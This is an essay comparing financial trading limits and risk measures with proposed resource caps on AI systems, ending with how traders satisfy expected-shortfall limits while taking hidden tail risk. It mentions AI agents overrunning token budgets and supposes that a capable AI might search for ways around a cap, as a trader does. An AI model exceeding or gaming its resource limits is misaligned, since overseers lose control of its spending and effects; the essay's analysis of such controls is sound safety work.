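# Position limits, credit limits and delegated spending authority as precedents for resource caps on AI systems

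## What a limit is, and why finance is offered as a precedent for AI

In finance, a limit is a ceiling on what a person, a firm or a program may do with money or assets. Banks limit how much a customer may borrow, exchanges limit how much of a contract one trader may hold, and most organisations limit how much a manager may spend without approval from someone more senior. Many of these limits now apply to software. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), a guide from the European Union's markets regulator, describes professional trading without algorithms as an exception.

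Some people who work on AI safety have begun to borrow from these controls. They propose capping an AI system's computing power, money, permissions or effects on the outside world, and some versions of the proposal call for a mathematical proof that the system cannot exceed the cap. Whether this makes sense depends on how financial limits work, and even the simplest of them has more parts than one might expect.

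### The parts of a limit

A trader at an investment firm might be allowed to hold at most 10,000 shares of one company. The trader's holding is called a *position*. It is *long* if the trader owns the shares, and so gains when the price rises. It is *short* if the trader has borrowed shares, sold them and still owes them, and so gains when the price falls. If long positions are counted as positive and short ones as negative, the limit allows any position from −10,000 to +10,000 shares.

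To change the position, the trader sends an *order*, an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity, often at a stated price or better. The order goes to a *broker*, a firm that trades on the market for others, and then to an *exchange*, which matches buyers with sellers. A match produces a *fill*, sometimes for only part of the order. Until it is matched, the order is *working*. If the trader buys with borrowed money or sells borrowed shares, the broker demands *margin*, a deposit against losses, and asks for more when the price moves against the trader.

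The limit on this trader has six parts. The resource is the company's shares, the measure is the trader's net holding, and the number is 10,000 shares. The point of enforcement is somewhere between the trader and the exchange, where software compares the measure with the number. The last two parts are the person who sets the number and the person, perhaps the same one, who may grant exceptions to it.

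The measure takes more thought than the number. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry's trade association, recommends counting working orders as well as the present position. Suppose the trader holds 7,000 shares, has a working order to buy 2,000 more, and now wants to buy another 1,500. Judged by holdings alone, the new order would bring the total to 8,500 and pass. If both orders fill, the trader ends up with 10,500. So the test for a new order to buy *q* shares is

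*p* + *B* + *q* ≤ 10,000,

where *p* is the current position and *B* the total of working buy orders. The test for a sale is the mirror image: *p* − *S* − *q* ≥ −10,000, with *S* the working sell orders. With no sell orders working, a trader who holds 7,000 shares could therefore sell 17,000 in one go and stay within the limit, which is one reason to cap the size of single orders separately. The position limit doesn't bound losses from churning either. Someone could buy and sell 10,000 shares all day, lose a little each time, and never breach it.

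According to FIA, limits can be enforced in the trader's own system, the broker's or the exchange's, and similar checks often run in more than one of them. US law puts particular weight on the broker. *Rule 15c3-5*, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2010, requires a broker to stop orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds before they enter the market. The broker must also keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer cannot loosen them.

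A trading limit does not really constrain a trader who sets it. FIA therefore wants staff independent of trading to manage the limits "whenever possible". ESMA expects the trading, risk management and compliance functions to set them together, and does not regard the head of a trading desk as independent of the desk's traders.

Exceptions need the same care, because business sometimes requires a bigger trade. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokers, recommends a process for requesting, approving and documenting a temporary increase and then returning the limit to its old value. FINRA has also found firms that let staff change thresholds during the day without approval or a recorded reason. Other firms had no procedure to make sure that temporary increases lapsed, which can leave a higher limit in place without anyone having decided to keep it.

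### Before or after, hard or soft

A limit can apply before an action or after it. Cboe's *Risk Controls Summary* describes both kinds on the company's futures exchange. The exchange checks a "pre-order" limit before it accepts an order and rejects the order if it fails the check, which can prevent a breach. The trading firm can still send other orders. The exchange checks a "post-execution" limit only after a trade has taken place, so this kind can at best keep a breach from growing.

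Firms can't always choose the first kind. FIA points out that a firm trading through several channels may struggle to establish its start-of-day positions in time. It calls the maximum-position check a "speed bump" against accidental overtrading, to be used with post-trade controls.

Limits also differ in whether someone can override them. A hard limit blocks an action, while a soft limit warns a person, who can then let the action proceed. ESMA does not count a limit as hard if the trader or the desk can release the order it holds, and says traders should not be able to get around a hard block by splitting the order into smaller ones. EU firms that trade by algorithm must have hard blocks. Soft blocks are optional, but ESMA strongly recommends them at lower thresholds and suggests that dismissing a warning should take some effort, such as re-entering the order's details. FINRA adds that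 staff should record why they released an order and that a supervisor should review the reasons. The effectiveness of a soft limit therefore depends on the judgement of the person warned and on any later review of that judgement.

### Principals and agents

Economists treat a firm's need to limit its own traders as a principal-agent problem. The principal delegates a task, and the agent, a person or program, carries it out. The agent's interests may differ from the principal's, and the agent knows and does things that the principal cannot see. A trader whose bonus grows with profits, but who does not repay losses, has a reason to take more risk than the firm wants, and the firm may not learn how much risk until the money is gone. Economists call the problem of hidden actions *moral hazard*. One remedy is to change the incentives, for example by deferring the bonus. A limit is a cruder remedy,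 but it requires less of the principal, who only has to observe the measure being limited and need not know the agent's motives or skill.

An agent with no conflicting interest can also do damage by mistake. Many of the controls above are meant to prevent this. FIA describes pre-trade controls as tools against "inadvertent market activity" from unauthorised access, system failures and errors. The distinction matters for the comparison with AI because a faulty program that hits a limit does not look for another way to trade, whereas a trader who wants the risk might, and so might a capable AI system with a goal that the limit obstructs.

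### What a cap on an AI system would bound

A resource cap is an upper bound on what an AI system may use or control: compute, money, permissions or external effects. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, motivate such caps with a team whose system of four AI agents ran up a bill of $47,000. Two of the agents had spent eleven days asking each other for clarification, and the team had set no budget. Ye and Tan's remedy is a list of resources, each with a budget *b*ᵢ, and the requirement that consumption up to any time *t* satisfy

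*c*ᵢ(*t*) ≤ *b*ᵢ for every resource *i*.

Their example budget allows 100,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes), 50 calls to outside services, 10 rounds of work and $5 of external cost. This is similar to a trader's position limit, except that a trader who reaches the limit can sell to make room, whereas an AI system can't reduce the amount it has already used.

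Compute and money have natural units. Permissions are partly a matter of scope. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), for example, would let a trading agent buy and sell three named shares but no options or futures, and would then set numerical limits on order value, exposure, daily loss and order count. External effects are harder to measure. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) proposes a running total of irreversible actions by a whole fleet of agents, in which trusted software records each action before it takes effect. In its experiments, checks on single actions approved every action while the total exceeded the risk limit by up to 48 times. The running total stayed within the limit in every run where the software had recorded the actions correctly. How to measure an irreversible action remains an open problem.

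Similar distinctions to those in trading apply here, with slight differences. In Ye and Tan's soft enforcement, the model is told its remaining budget, so the warning goes to the agent itself. They cite earlier work in which models often overran tight budgets. In their hard enforcement, a separate monitor adds up consumption after each action and halts the agent if it has exceeded its budget. But the monitor gets a call's token count only when the call ends, so the token limit is enforced only after the tokens have been used. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time it was stopped. The paper's "zero conservation violations" over 50 trials means that the budgets handed out never added up to more than the total, not that each agent stayed within its budget.

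Another of their experiments ran 70 programming problems twice, once with a cap of 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, and once with no token cap and up to six rounds. Average use was 90% lower in the capped runs, at 3,461 tokens compared with 34,606. The share of problems solved was also lower, at 52.9% compared with 60.0%, but with only 70 problems that difference could be due to chance. The reduction in tokens probably came mostly from the budget notices in the prompt and the smaller number of rounds, since the average capped run came nowhere near 50,000 tokens. The experiment's design can't separate those two effects.

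### Guaranteed safe AI and the appeal of a number

The most ambitious proposals call for a proof that a cap will hold. They belong to a family of approaches that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines by three components. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* provides a quantitative assurance, such as a formal proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

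The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe over *n* steps will in reality be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001 and *n* is 1,000, that lower bound is about 37%.

Specifications are also hard to write. Nobody has a formal definition of "harmful advice" that would work in real conversations. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from none at all to one that encodes everything humans might want, and they place hand-written specifications for limited, easily expressed properties fairly low on that scale. A numerical cap belongs in that category. It takes one line to write, and people will rarely disagree about whether it has been exceeded. If the cap applies only to the program's outputs, it also needs very little world model, because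 the verifier can ignore the outputs' consequences. One of the paper's examples is an AI system that manages a data centre, whose specification includes compliance with legal caps on compute.

*Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) applies the idea to finance. It turns the SEC's market access rule into constraints on AI trading agents and uses Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, to test each action against them. The paper's promise of proof that "erroneous orders cannot physically reach the market" is too strong, because an order can satisfy every price and size threshold and still be a mistake, and a proof about the check does not cover orders that bypass it. The SEC's rule was already in force in 2012, when Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of erroneous trading. SEC (2013) found that the firm had not linked the account used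 for those trades to its automated controls on overall exposure.

A further worry is that the number being limited is only a proxy. Shares held stand in for risk, and compute stands in for what an AI system could do with it. Dalrymple and colleagues, citing Goodhart's law, warn that a proxy which tracks the real concern in ordinary conditions can stop tracking it once something optimises against the proxy. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes legal ceilings on the "agency level" of AI systems, by analogy with emission standards and caps on training compute. Such a ceiling could be written as an inequality as short as the trader's, but nearly all the difficulty would lie in measuring agency.

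### The precedent

Finance is an attractive precedent for AI because it has limited fast automated agents for decades, with real money at stake and a public record of some of the failures. FIA says its recommended practices apply to AI as well as to existing technology. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes using circuit breakers, which automatically pause trading, for whole economies of AI agents. Financial regulators are working on the same problem. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that human review of each action is unrealistic at the speed AI agents trade, according to Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*. The following month, Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reported that the bank was looking at kill switches, which stop a system's activity at once.

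Still, most of the programs that finance learned to limit did not search for ways around their limits. Goldstein (2026), in a paper for the European Central Bank's annual forum, notes that algorithmic trading is not new and that AI agents differ because they act autonomously and make their own decisions. Financial limits are also easier to enforce because shares come in countable units, an order has to reach an exchange before it takes effect, and a broker with its own money at risk often stands in between. An AI system's compute may be spread over several providers, and its influence on people has no unit of measurement. So the question is which of finance's controls work because of their design and which depend on conditions that AI systems may not meet.

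## Four measures of exposure: notional, sensitivity, value at risk and stress loss

A limit of 10,000 shares suits a trader who deals only in one company's shares, because every share gains or loses the same amount. It suits a trader in *derivatives*, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, much less well. Two derivatives that refer to the same number of shares can respond very differently to the same fall in price. A firm that allows derivatives therefore has to choose what to measure, usually notional, sensitivity, value at risk or stress loss. The choice can change which of two traders appears to be taking more risk.

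### Two books

Traders call a collection of positions a *book*. Book A holds $10 million of one company's shares. The standard deviation of the shares' daily percentage price changes, called their daily *volatility*, is 1%.

Book B consists of options on the same shares. A *put option* gives its buyer the right to sell a share at a fixed price, the *strike*, on a set date. A *call option* gives the right to buy. The seller of either is paid a *premium* upfront. Book B has sold puts on $50 million of shares, with a strike 10% below today's price. If the price ends less than 10% down, the buyers have no reason to use their right and Book B keeps the premium. If it ends 20% down, Book B must pay 90% of the original price for shares worth 80% of it, and loses 10% of $50 million, or $5 million.

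| Measure | Book A: $10m of shares | Book B: sold puts on $50m of shares |
|---|---|---|
| Gross notional | $10m | $50m |
| Delta-equivalent exposure | $10m | $1m |
| One-day 99% value at risk | $233,000 | $23,000 |
| One-day 97.5% expected shortfall | $234,000 | $23,000 |
| Loss in a 20% fall | $2m | $5m before premium |

Book B is riskier by notional and stress loss, but Book A is ten times as risky by the three measures in between.

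### Notional and delta

Notional is the face value of the assets that a position refers to:

notional = *q* × *S*,

where *q* is the number of shares and *S* their price. *Gross* notional adds up all positions regardless of direction, while *net* notional subtracts the short ones from the long ones. Suppose a trader owns $30 million of shares and has also sold $30 million of them through *futures*, which are agreements to trade at a set price on a later date. Gross notional is $60 million and net notional is zero. The net figure is the better guide in this case, since a loss on the shares brings a matching gain on the futures. With options the two sides often don't match.

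Notional requires no assumption about how prices behave, but an option that will almost certainly expire worthless counts as much as a share. Book B's $50 million still reflects a possible loss. If the company failed and its shares became worthless, Book B would lose $45 million less the premium, and Book A would lose $10 million.

*Sensitivity* is the change in a position's value for a small change in one market variable. *Delta*, written δ, is the sensitivity to the share price: the change in an option's value when the price rises by $1. The delta-equivalent exposure of a book is

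*D* = Σ *q*ᵢ × δᵢ × *S*,

with *q*ᵢ negative for anything the trader has sold. If the price changes by a small percentage *m*, the book gains or loses about *D* × *m*. A share has a delta of 1. A put gains when the price falls, so its delta lies between −1 and 0, and selling it reverses the sign. Book B's puts have a delta of 0.02 from the seller's side, which makes the book equivalent to $1 million of shares. In a 1% fall it loses roughly $10,000, and Book A loses $100,000.

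Nobody can read a delta off the market. It comes from a pricing model, most often the Black–Scholes formula, in which a call has a delta of *N*(*d*₁) and a put *N*(*d*₁) − 1, with

*d*₁ = [ln(*S*/*K*) + (*r* + σ²/2)*T*] / (σ√*T*).

Here *K* is the strike, *r* the interest rate, *T* the time to expiry, σ the volatility and *N* the cumulative normal distribution. With an interest rate of zero, Book B's delta of 0.02 implies about 27 trading days to expiry. Delta depends heavily on σ. If someone enters a daily volatility of 2% instead of 1%, the delta rises to 0.14 and Book B's exposure rises from $1 million to about $7 million, even though no one has traded.

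Delta is also only valid near the current price. A delta limit doesn't cover *gamma*, the rate at which delta changes as the price moves, or *vega*, the sensitivity to volatility. After a 20% fall, Book B's puts would behave almost exactly like shares, and its delta-equivalent exposure would be about $40 million.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Value at risk (VaR) is a quantile of the distribution of losses. For a confidence level α and a loss *L* over a set period, it is the smallest amount ℓ for which

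P(*L* > ℓ) ≤ 1 − α.

A one-day 99% VaR of $233,000 means that the book should lose more than that on no more than one day in a hundred. If price changes follow a normal distribution and the book's value moves in proportion to *D*, then

VaR = *z* × σ × |*D*|,

where *z* is 2.33 for 99%. This is the delta approximation, and it produces both VaR figures in the table.

The approximation accounts for only a small part of Book B's low figure. Repricing the puts with Black–Scholes after a 2.33% fall gives a loss of about $35,500, still less than a sixth of Book A's. The bigger cause is that 99% VaR leaves out losses beyond the worst day in a hundred, and the puts lose the most in falls much rarer than that. Under a normal distribution with 1% daily volatility, a 20% fall in a day is a 20-standard-deviation event and practically impossible.

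Some firms use past price changes instead of assuming a normal distribution. They reprice the book under each of the last 500 daily price changes and take the fifth-worst loss as the 99% VaR. If those 500 days include no crash, Book B looks safe again. Even four crashes might leave the fifth-worst loss nearly unchanged.

Expected shortfall is meant to fix this. It is the average loss in the worst cases rather than the threshold at which they begin:

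ES = [1/(1 − α)] × ∫ VaR(*u*) d*u*, with *u* running from α to 1.

For a normal distribution, 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.34 × σ × |*D*|, almost the same as 99% VaR, so for Book B in the table it reveals no more risk than VaR does. The two measures differ much only if the modeller includes rare large losses. Suppose that a 20% fall has a 0.2% chance of happening each day, or about once in two years of trading, and that other days are as before. VaR hardly changes, at about $241,000 for Book A and $24,000 for Book B. Expected shortfall rises to about $378,000 for Book A and $422,000 for Book B, so Book B now ranks as riskier.

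Expected shortfall also adds up more reliably across a firm than VaR does. Take two independent loans of $1 million, each with a 0.8% chance of total loss. The 99% VaR of each is zero, because the chance of any loss is below 1%. The chance that at least one fails is about 1.6%, so the VaR of the pair is $1 million. So a bank that sets a VaR limit for each desk can't assume that its total VaR will stay within the sum of those limits. The expected shortfall of a combined book never exceeds the sum of its parts' expected shortfalls. At 99%, it is $800,000 for each loan and about $1 million for the pair.

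But expected shortfall is harder to check than VaR. A bank can test a 99% VaR by counting the days on which it lost more than that amount, which should be two or three a year. To test expected shortfall, it has to judge whether the average of those few losses was close to its estimate.

### Stress loss, and why the rankings disagree

Stress loss involves no probabilities. Someone specifies a scenario *s*, and the firm reprices the book under it:

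stress loss = *V*(today) − *V*(*s*).

Stress loss misses risks that appear only in scenarios nobody has specified. If Book B had sold calls with a strike 10% above the price instead of puts with a strike 10% below it, a 20% fall would cost it nothing, and the firm would have to test a 20% rise to find the risk.

The size of the move matters even when its direction is right. If we count only what the puts pay at expiry, both books lose $1.25 million in a 12.5% fall. Book A loses more in any smaller fall, and Book B loses more in any larger one. A stress test with a 12% fall would therefore have ranked the books the same way as VaR.

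This explains the table. Delta describes exposure to the next small move, VaR to an ordinary bad day, the stress test to a 20% fall, and notional to something close to a total collapse. Which book is riskier depends on which of these events the firm most needs to survive, and someone has to decide that before choosing a measure.

### India's move from notional to delta

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) faced this choice in a very large options market. From March 2020 it limited each participant's options on a share index to ₹5 billion of net notional, excluding positions backed by shares or cash. SEBI's *Consultation Paper on Enhancing Trading Convenience and Strengthening Risk Monitoring*, published in February 2025, describes the flaw in this limit. A participant could buy calls with a strike near the current price and sell the same number with a strike far above it. The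 notionals cancelled, so the position used none of the limit. But if the bought calls had a delta of 0.5 and the sold calls 0.05, the position behaved like an outright purchase of 45% of the face value.

SEBI examined the 50 largest holders on each side of two index products for every trading day of November 2024. In 89% of cases, their delta-equivalent exposure was within the ₹5 billion limit. In 1% of cases, it was above ₹100 billion, twenty times the limit, although the net notional was far smaller.

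Measuring exposure by notional also made limits too strict. When total positions in the derivatives of a single share reached 95% of a market-wide limit, a ban took effect and participants could only close existing positions. Options with strikes far from the share price counted at full face value, so someone could buy large quantities cheaply and trigger a ban. SEBI recalculated the bans for July to September 2024 using delta-equivalent positions and a new market-wide limit, and the number fell from 366 to 27. It changed the measure and the limit together, so the test can't show how much each contributed.

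SEBI set the new rules in *Measures for Enhancing Trading Convenience and Strengthening Risk Monitoring in Equity Derivatives* (2025), a circular of 29 May. A participant may end the day with at most ₹15 billion (about $175 million) of net delta-equivalent exposure in options on an index. The long and short sides are each capped separately at ₹100 billion. The consultation had proposed ₹5 billion net and ₹15 billion gross. Positions in index futures are still measured by notional value, which makes little difference because a future has a delta of 1.

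An example in the circular shows why SEBI also wanted a gross limit. A client has sold 400 calls and 400 puts, each with an absolute delta of 0.5. The deltas cancel, so the net exposure is zero on a notional of 800, but the client would lose money on a large move in either direction. SEBI acknowledged in its consultation that delta leaves out gamma and vega. It chose a gross delta limit as a rough substitute because separate limits on gamma and vega would be complex.

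FIA's *SEBI* (2025), a letter answering the consultation, doubted that this would work because options close to expiry with strikes far from the current price can have a low gross delta too. Book B has this problem, since its gross delta is $1 million, the same as its net delta. FIA also objected that a gross limit restricts people who have bought both calls and puts and can lose no more than the premium they paid. Delta can also change without any trading. In one of FIA's examples, a 2% rise in the index increased a position's use of the limit by about 50%.

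FIA asked SEBI to keep an end-of-day limit on gross notional. Its members include firms that the new limits would bind, so it had an interest in looser ones, but these objections are sound. Its claim that delta-based limits are uncommon is less convincing, since its own table of major markets shows that Hong Kong and South Korea use them for index derivatives. The same table shows that the US exchange CME uses net notional.

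The end-of-day limits did not stop some participants from building outsized positions during the day on which options expired, so SEBI soon added intraday limits. Its *Framework for Intraday Position Limits Monitoring for Equity Index Derivatives* (2025) set these at ₹50 billion net and ₹100 billion on each side, starting that October. Limits on brokers, which cover all of a broker's clients together, were still in notional terms at the end of the year. SEBI's *Review of existing position limits for Trading Members in Equity Derivatives Segment*, a consultation paper of December 2025, proposed moving them to delta so that the same measure would apply to clients and brokers.

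### Basel's move from value at risk to expected shortfall

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets common standards for the world's large banks, has changed its measure as well. Its rules limit trading indirectly. They require a bank to hold *capital*, shareholders' money that can absorb losses, in proportion to the risk it measures, so its capital limits how much risk it can take. Under the older rules, a bank with an approved model calculates its requirement from a ten-day 99% VaR. Because the 2008 financial crisis showed that banks held too little capital against trading losses, the Committee adopted the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book in 2016 and revised it in 2019. For banks that use their own models, it replaces VaR with 97.5% expected shortfall, calibrated to a period of market stress.

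Ten years later, the change is only partly in force. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) lists Canada and Japan among the places that have implemented it. The UK plans to introduce the standardised rules in 2027 and internal models in 2028. The US published a new proposal in March 2026 without a starting date. The EU postponed the rules twice. According to the European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*, they take effect there on 1 January 2027, with three years of relief unless the European Parliament or the Council objects to it.

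The new rules were supposed to improve banks' own models, but where they do apply, many banks avoid expected shortfall and use a standardised approach instead. Its main component is a formula based on sensitivities, with weights that regulators set. Some of the largest banks, including Canada's BMO and Switzerland's UBS, chose this approach, according to Wood (2026) in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*. Bautzer (2026) reports in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* that the EU's temporary relief has done little to make internal models more popular. Risk managers expect further reform to increase the use of internal models only slightly, on a limited number of trading desks, according to Wilkes (2026) in *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*.

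One reason is the effort needed to show that a model deserves trust. Each desk must pass a test comparing the profits and losses its model explains with those its positions produce. A desk that fails must use the standardised approach. The bank must also find a minimum number of real prices over twelve months for every market variable in the model, and variables that fall short can add heavily to its capital requirement. The European Commission found that desks sometimes fail the profit-and-loss test for reasons other than defects in the model. For three years it will use the test only for monitoring, require fewer observed prices, and let banks run the calculation weekly instead of daily. Permanent rules are still to come. On 3 December, *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that the Commission would probably drop a discount for the standardised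 approach from the final version of the reforms.

### A count or a model

Anyone who counts the same contracts gets the same notional, but two competent risk departments can calculate different deltas for the same option, mostly because they estimate volatility differently. A limit based on a model therefore has to specify whose model counts. India's largest exchange, NSE, settled this by publishing its formula. Its *Standard Operating Procedure for Future Equivalent (FutEq)/(Delta) Intraday Position Limits Monitoring* (2025) prescribes Black–Scholes with the current index price, the central bank's lending rate, the minutes left to expiry and the previous day's volatility, which the exchange uses so that participants can predict the result.

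Making the formula predictable also makes it less accurate. On the morning of a crash, it would still use the previous day's volatility, when the market was calm. It also applies one volatility to every strike, whereas traders usually use a higher one to price index puts with strikes far below the index, so they would compute larger deltas than the exchange for puts like those in Book B.

Such formulas need upkeep even when nobody wants to change the limit. When NSE moved the close of derivatives trading on expiry days from 15:30 to 15:40, it had to adjust the formula's time to expiry, as set out in *Changes in Future Equivalent (FutEq)/(Delta) Intraday Position Limits Monitoring* (2026). The extra ten minutes hardly matter a week before expiry, but at 15:00 on the last day they increase the time remaining from 30 to 40 minutes. Upkeep also gives people a chance to change the measured exposure.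 JPMorgan's reported VaR fell sharply in 2012 when the bank replaced its VaR model.

The number of contracts a trader holds changes only through trading, so checking every order can keep it below a limit indefinitely. Delta, VaR and stress loss also change when the market moves, and then there is no order to block. India's exchange handles this by taking at least four snapshots a day at random times. After most breaches, it allows 15 minutes before taking another. Proving that a program never exceeds its contract limit requires only a correct count and a check that no order can bypass. A proof about its VaR would also depend on an assumed distribution of price changes.

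The trouble in India came from netting, so it doesn't show that simple counts fail. An ordinary option's delta never exceeds 1 in absolute value, so a book's delta-equivalent exposure can't exceed its gross notional. A limit of ₹5 billion on gross notional would have stopped the positions of more than ₹100 billion that SEBI found. It would also have stopped a great deal of low-risk hedged trading, which is the usual objection to gross limits.

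### Several limits at once

A firm can apply several limits to a book at once, so that a position that looks small by one measure may still breach another limit. Suppose the only limit is $10 million of delta-equivalent exposure. Book A just fits. But a trader, or one of the AI agents that now place options orders, could also sell Book B's puts on $500 million of shares, which would lose $50 million if the shares fell 20%. A VaR limit of $233,000 calculated by the delta approximation would allow the same position. There are proofs that a VaR limit can lead a trader to accept larger extreme losses. Adding a gross notional limit of $60 million would reduce the loss on these puts in the same fall to at most $6 million. Adding a $3 million stress limit as well would restrict the trader to puts on $30 million of shares.

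The delta and VaR limits both fail here because they use the same delta. A second limit adds most when it doesn't share the first one's assumptions. Notional doesn't depend on a volatility estimate, and stress loss doesn't depend on the probability of the scenario. In its circular, SEBI similarly asks exchanges to monitor the largest positions in single shares at both the delta and the notional level. FIA reports that trading firms already have strict internal controls on gamma, vega and other sensitivities.

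Every extra limit also blocks some harmless positions. The trader with $30 million of shares and $30 million of offsetting futures has almost no market risk but would use up the whole $60 million gross notional limit. Limits that tighten as prices move can do wider damage. FIA warned that a strict net delta limit could force *market makers*, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, to sell into a falling market all at once instead of spreading out their sales.

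One sensible arrangement is to apply a hard limit on the count to every order, set loosely enough to leave room for hedging, and to check tighter limits on delta, VaR and stress loss at intervals, with some time to correct a breach. The count limit still applies if the model is wrong, but it is loose enough that the loss could be large.

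## How a trader can satisfy a limit and still take the risk

Book B stayed within a VaR limit because its large losses were too rare to affect VaR. A trader who wants more risk than the firm allows can look for such positions, and there are theorems about when the search will succeed. A better measure helps against this kind of evasion, but it helps much less when the trader can influence how the firm calculates the measure, as happened at JPMorgan in 2012.

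### Traders who don't bear the large losses

Economists describe a person's attitude to risk with a *utility function* *u*(*x*), which assigns a value to each gain or loss *x*. A cautious person's function is concave: each extra dollar gained is worth a little less than the one before, and each extra dollar lost hurts a little more. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people often treat losses differently. Their *S-shaped* function is concave for gains but convex for losses, so the second million lost hurts less than the first. A standard example is

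*u*(*x*) = *x*^γ for gains and *u*(*x*) = −*k*(−*x*)^γ for losses,

with *k* positive and γ between 0 and 1.

Armstrong and Brigo (2017) point out in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* that such preferences can be rational. A trader who ruins a bank loses a job and perhaps a reputation, however large the loss. The bank's shareholders have limited liability, so they can't lose more than they invested. For the trader or the shareholders, a $10 billion loss may be no worse than one of $1 billion.

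A trader with these preferences would rather risk a rare, enormous loss than a more frequent, smaller one. A one-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 billion and a one-in-4,000 chance of losing $4 billion both have an average loss of $1 million. But if γ = ½, the second lowers the trader's expected utility by only half as much, because the square root of the loss is twice as big and the probability is a quarter as big.

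### Selling a rare disaster

Suppose a trader sells a contract that pays the buyer an amount *L* if a rare event happens. The event has probability *p*, and the buyer pays a premium of *qL* upfront. Ignoring interest, the trader gains *qL* with probability 1 − *p* and loses (1 − *q*)*L* with probability *p*.

If *p* is below 1%, 99% VaR excludes the event, so VaR is −*qL*, a gain, however large *L* is. The more of these contracts the trader sells, the safer the book looks, even if the buyer pays only a fair price.

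Expected shortfall is harder to fool because it includes the disaster. If it covers the worst fraction *a* of cases, and *p* is smaller than *a*, then

ES = [*p*(1 − *q*)*L* − (*a* − *p*)*qL*] / *a* = (*p*/*a* − *q*)*L*.

The trader loses (1 − *q*)*L* in the disaster and keeps the premium in the rest of the worst cases. Expected shortfall therefore falls as *L* grows whenever *q*/*p* is greater than 1/*a*. When expected shortfall is measured over the worst 1% of cases, this happens if the contract's price as a fraction of its payout (*q*) is more than 100 times the probability of the disaster (*p*).

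For example, let *p* be 0.001% and *L* $1 billion, so that the average payout is $10,000. If the premium is $200,000, expected shortfall is $800,000 and the position uses part of the limit. If the premium is $2 million, expected shortfall is −$1 million. Selling ten times as much lowers expected shortfall to −$10 million, although the trader could now lose almost $10 billion.

A negative figure also makes room for other risks. Armstrong and Brigo (2020), in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, define a *ρ-arbitrage*, where ρ is the risk measure, as a position that costs nothing or less, has zero or negative measured risk, and has some chance of making money. If *X* is such a position, a trader can add any multiple λ of it to any portfolio *Y*:

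ρ(*Y* + λ*X*) ≤ ρ(*Y*) + λρ(*X*) ≤ ρ(*Y*).

The first step needs the rule for combined books given earlier, and it also needs expected shortfall to be proportional to size, so that multiplying a position by λ multiplies its expected shortfall by λ. The limit can fail because this proportionality lets the trader repeat a favourable trade without end. Armstrong and Brigo prove that, against a trader who cares only about average gains and ignores losses, the limit fails exactly when the market contains a ρ-arbitrage. Making the limit stricter doesn't help, since the trader can use the same trade to get around any limit the firm sets.

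Their 2017 paper proves the corresponding result for S-shaped utility. If the ratio of price to probability has no upper bound, the trader can get as close to the highest possible utility with an expected-shortfall limit as without one. The proof uses a contract like the one above and makes the disaster increasingly rare and large.

### Why the standard model contains such trades

In the Black–Scholes model, some contracts cost 100 times their average payout whenever a share's expected return μ differs from the interest rate *r*. The model prices an option at the average amount it would pay if the share's expected return were *r*. Shares usually return more than that because investors want to be paid for taking risk. Option prices are therefore calculated as if crashes were more likely than they are.

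Consider an outcome *z* standard deviations below the average, over a period of *T* years. The ratio of price to probability is

exp(*zs*√*T* − *s*²*T*/2), where *s* = (μ − *r*)/σ.

The quantity *s* is the *Sharpe ratio*, the expected return above the interest rate divided by the volatility. If *s* is positive, the ratio of price to probability grows without bound as *z* increases, so there is always a crash remote enough for the trader to satisfy the limit and still take the risk. If the share is expected to return less than the interest rate, the trader can sell contracts on extreme rises instead.

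The crash may have to be extremely unlikely. With a Sharpe ratio of 1 over one year, the trader has to sell contracts on falls of at least 4.9 standard deviations to reach a ratio of 100. Such a fall has a probability of about one in two million, and the trader would have to promise to pay about $21 billion to collect $1 million in premiums. With a Sharpe ratio of 0.4, closer to that of a broad share index, the fall has to be at least 11.6 standard deviations. Its probability is about 10⁻³¹, and the trader would have to promise more money than exists to collect one dollar.

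The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. The market must be *complete*, meaning traders can buy or sell any payoff that depends on the share price. Traders must also be able to trade any quantity without moving the price, and buyers must believe that the traders will pay. The argument fails if there is a limit on gross notional. With a cap of $60 million, the trader with the Sharpe ratio of 1 could collect less than $3,000.

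Whether a limit constrains a trader also depends on access to derivatives. In a market with only normally distributed assets and a riskless one, a 99% expected-shortfall limit fails to constrain the trader only if the best available Sharpe ratio over the period is above about 2.67. Armstrong and Brigo consider a ratio that high unrealistic for periods of a year or less.

Real option markets are less reassuring than the Black–Scholes figures, because crashes happen more often than a normal distribution implies and investors pay a lot for protection. Armstrong and Brigo took the quoted buying and selling prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, on five days in February 2014. They then searched for combinations of options that would defeat an expected-shortfall limit. They found such combinations on all five days under both probability models they tried, even for limits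 that covered only the worst 0.4% of cases, so a 99% limit, which covers the worst 1%, would also have failed.

The exact threshold is uncertain, since two runs of the same simulation for one of the days gave 0.29% and below 0.01%. The test also assumes that the trader can multiply the position without changing the quoted prices. Still, it shows that the problem can arise with a limited set of options and with trading costs, so it isn't confined to an idealised market.

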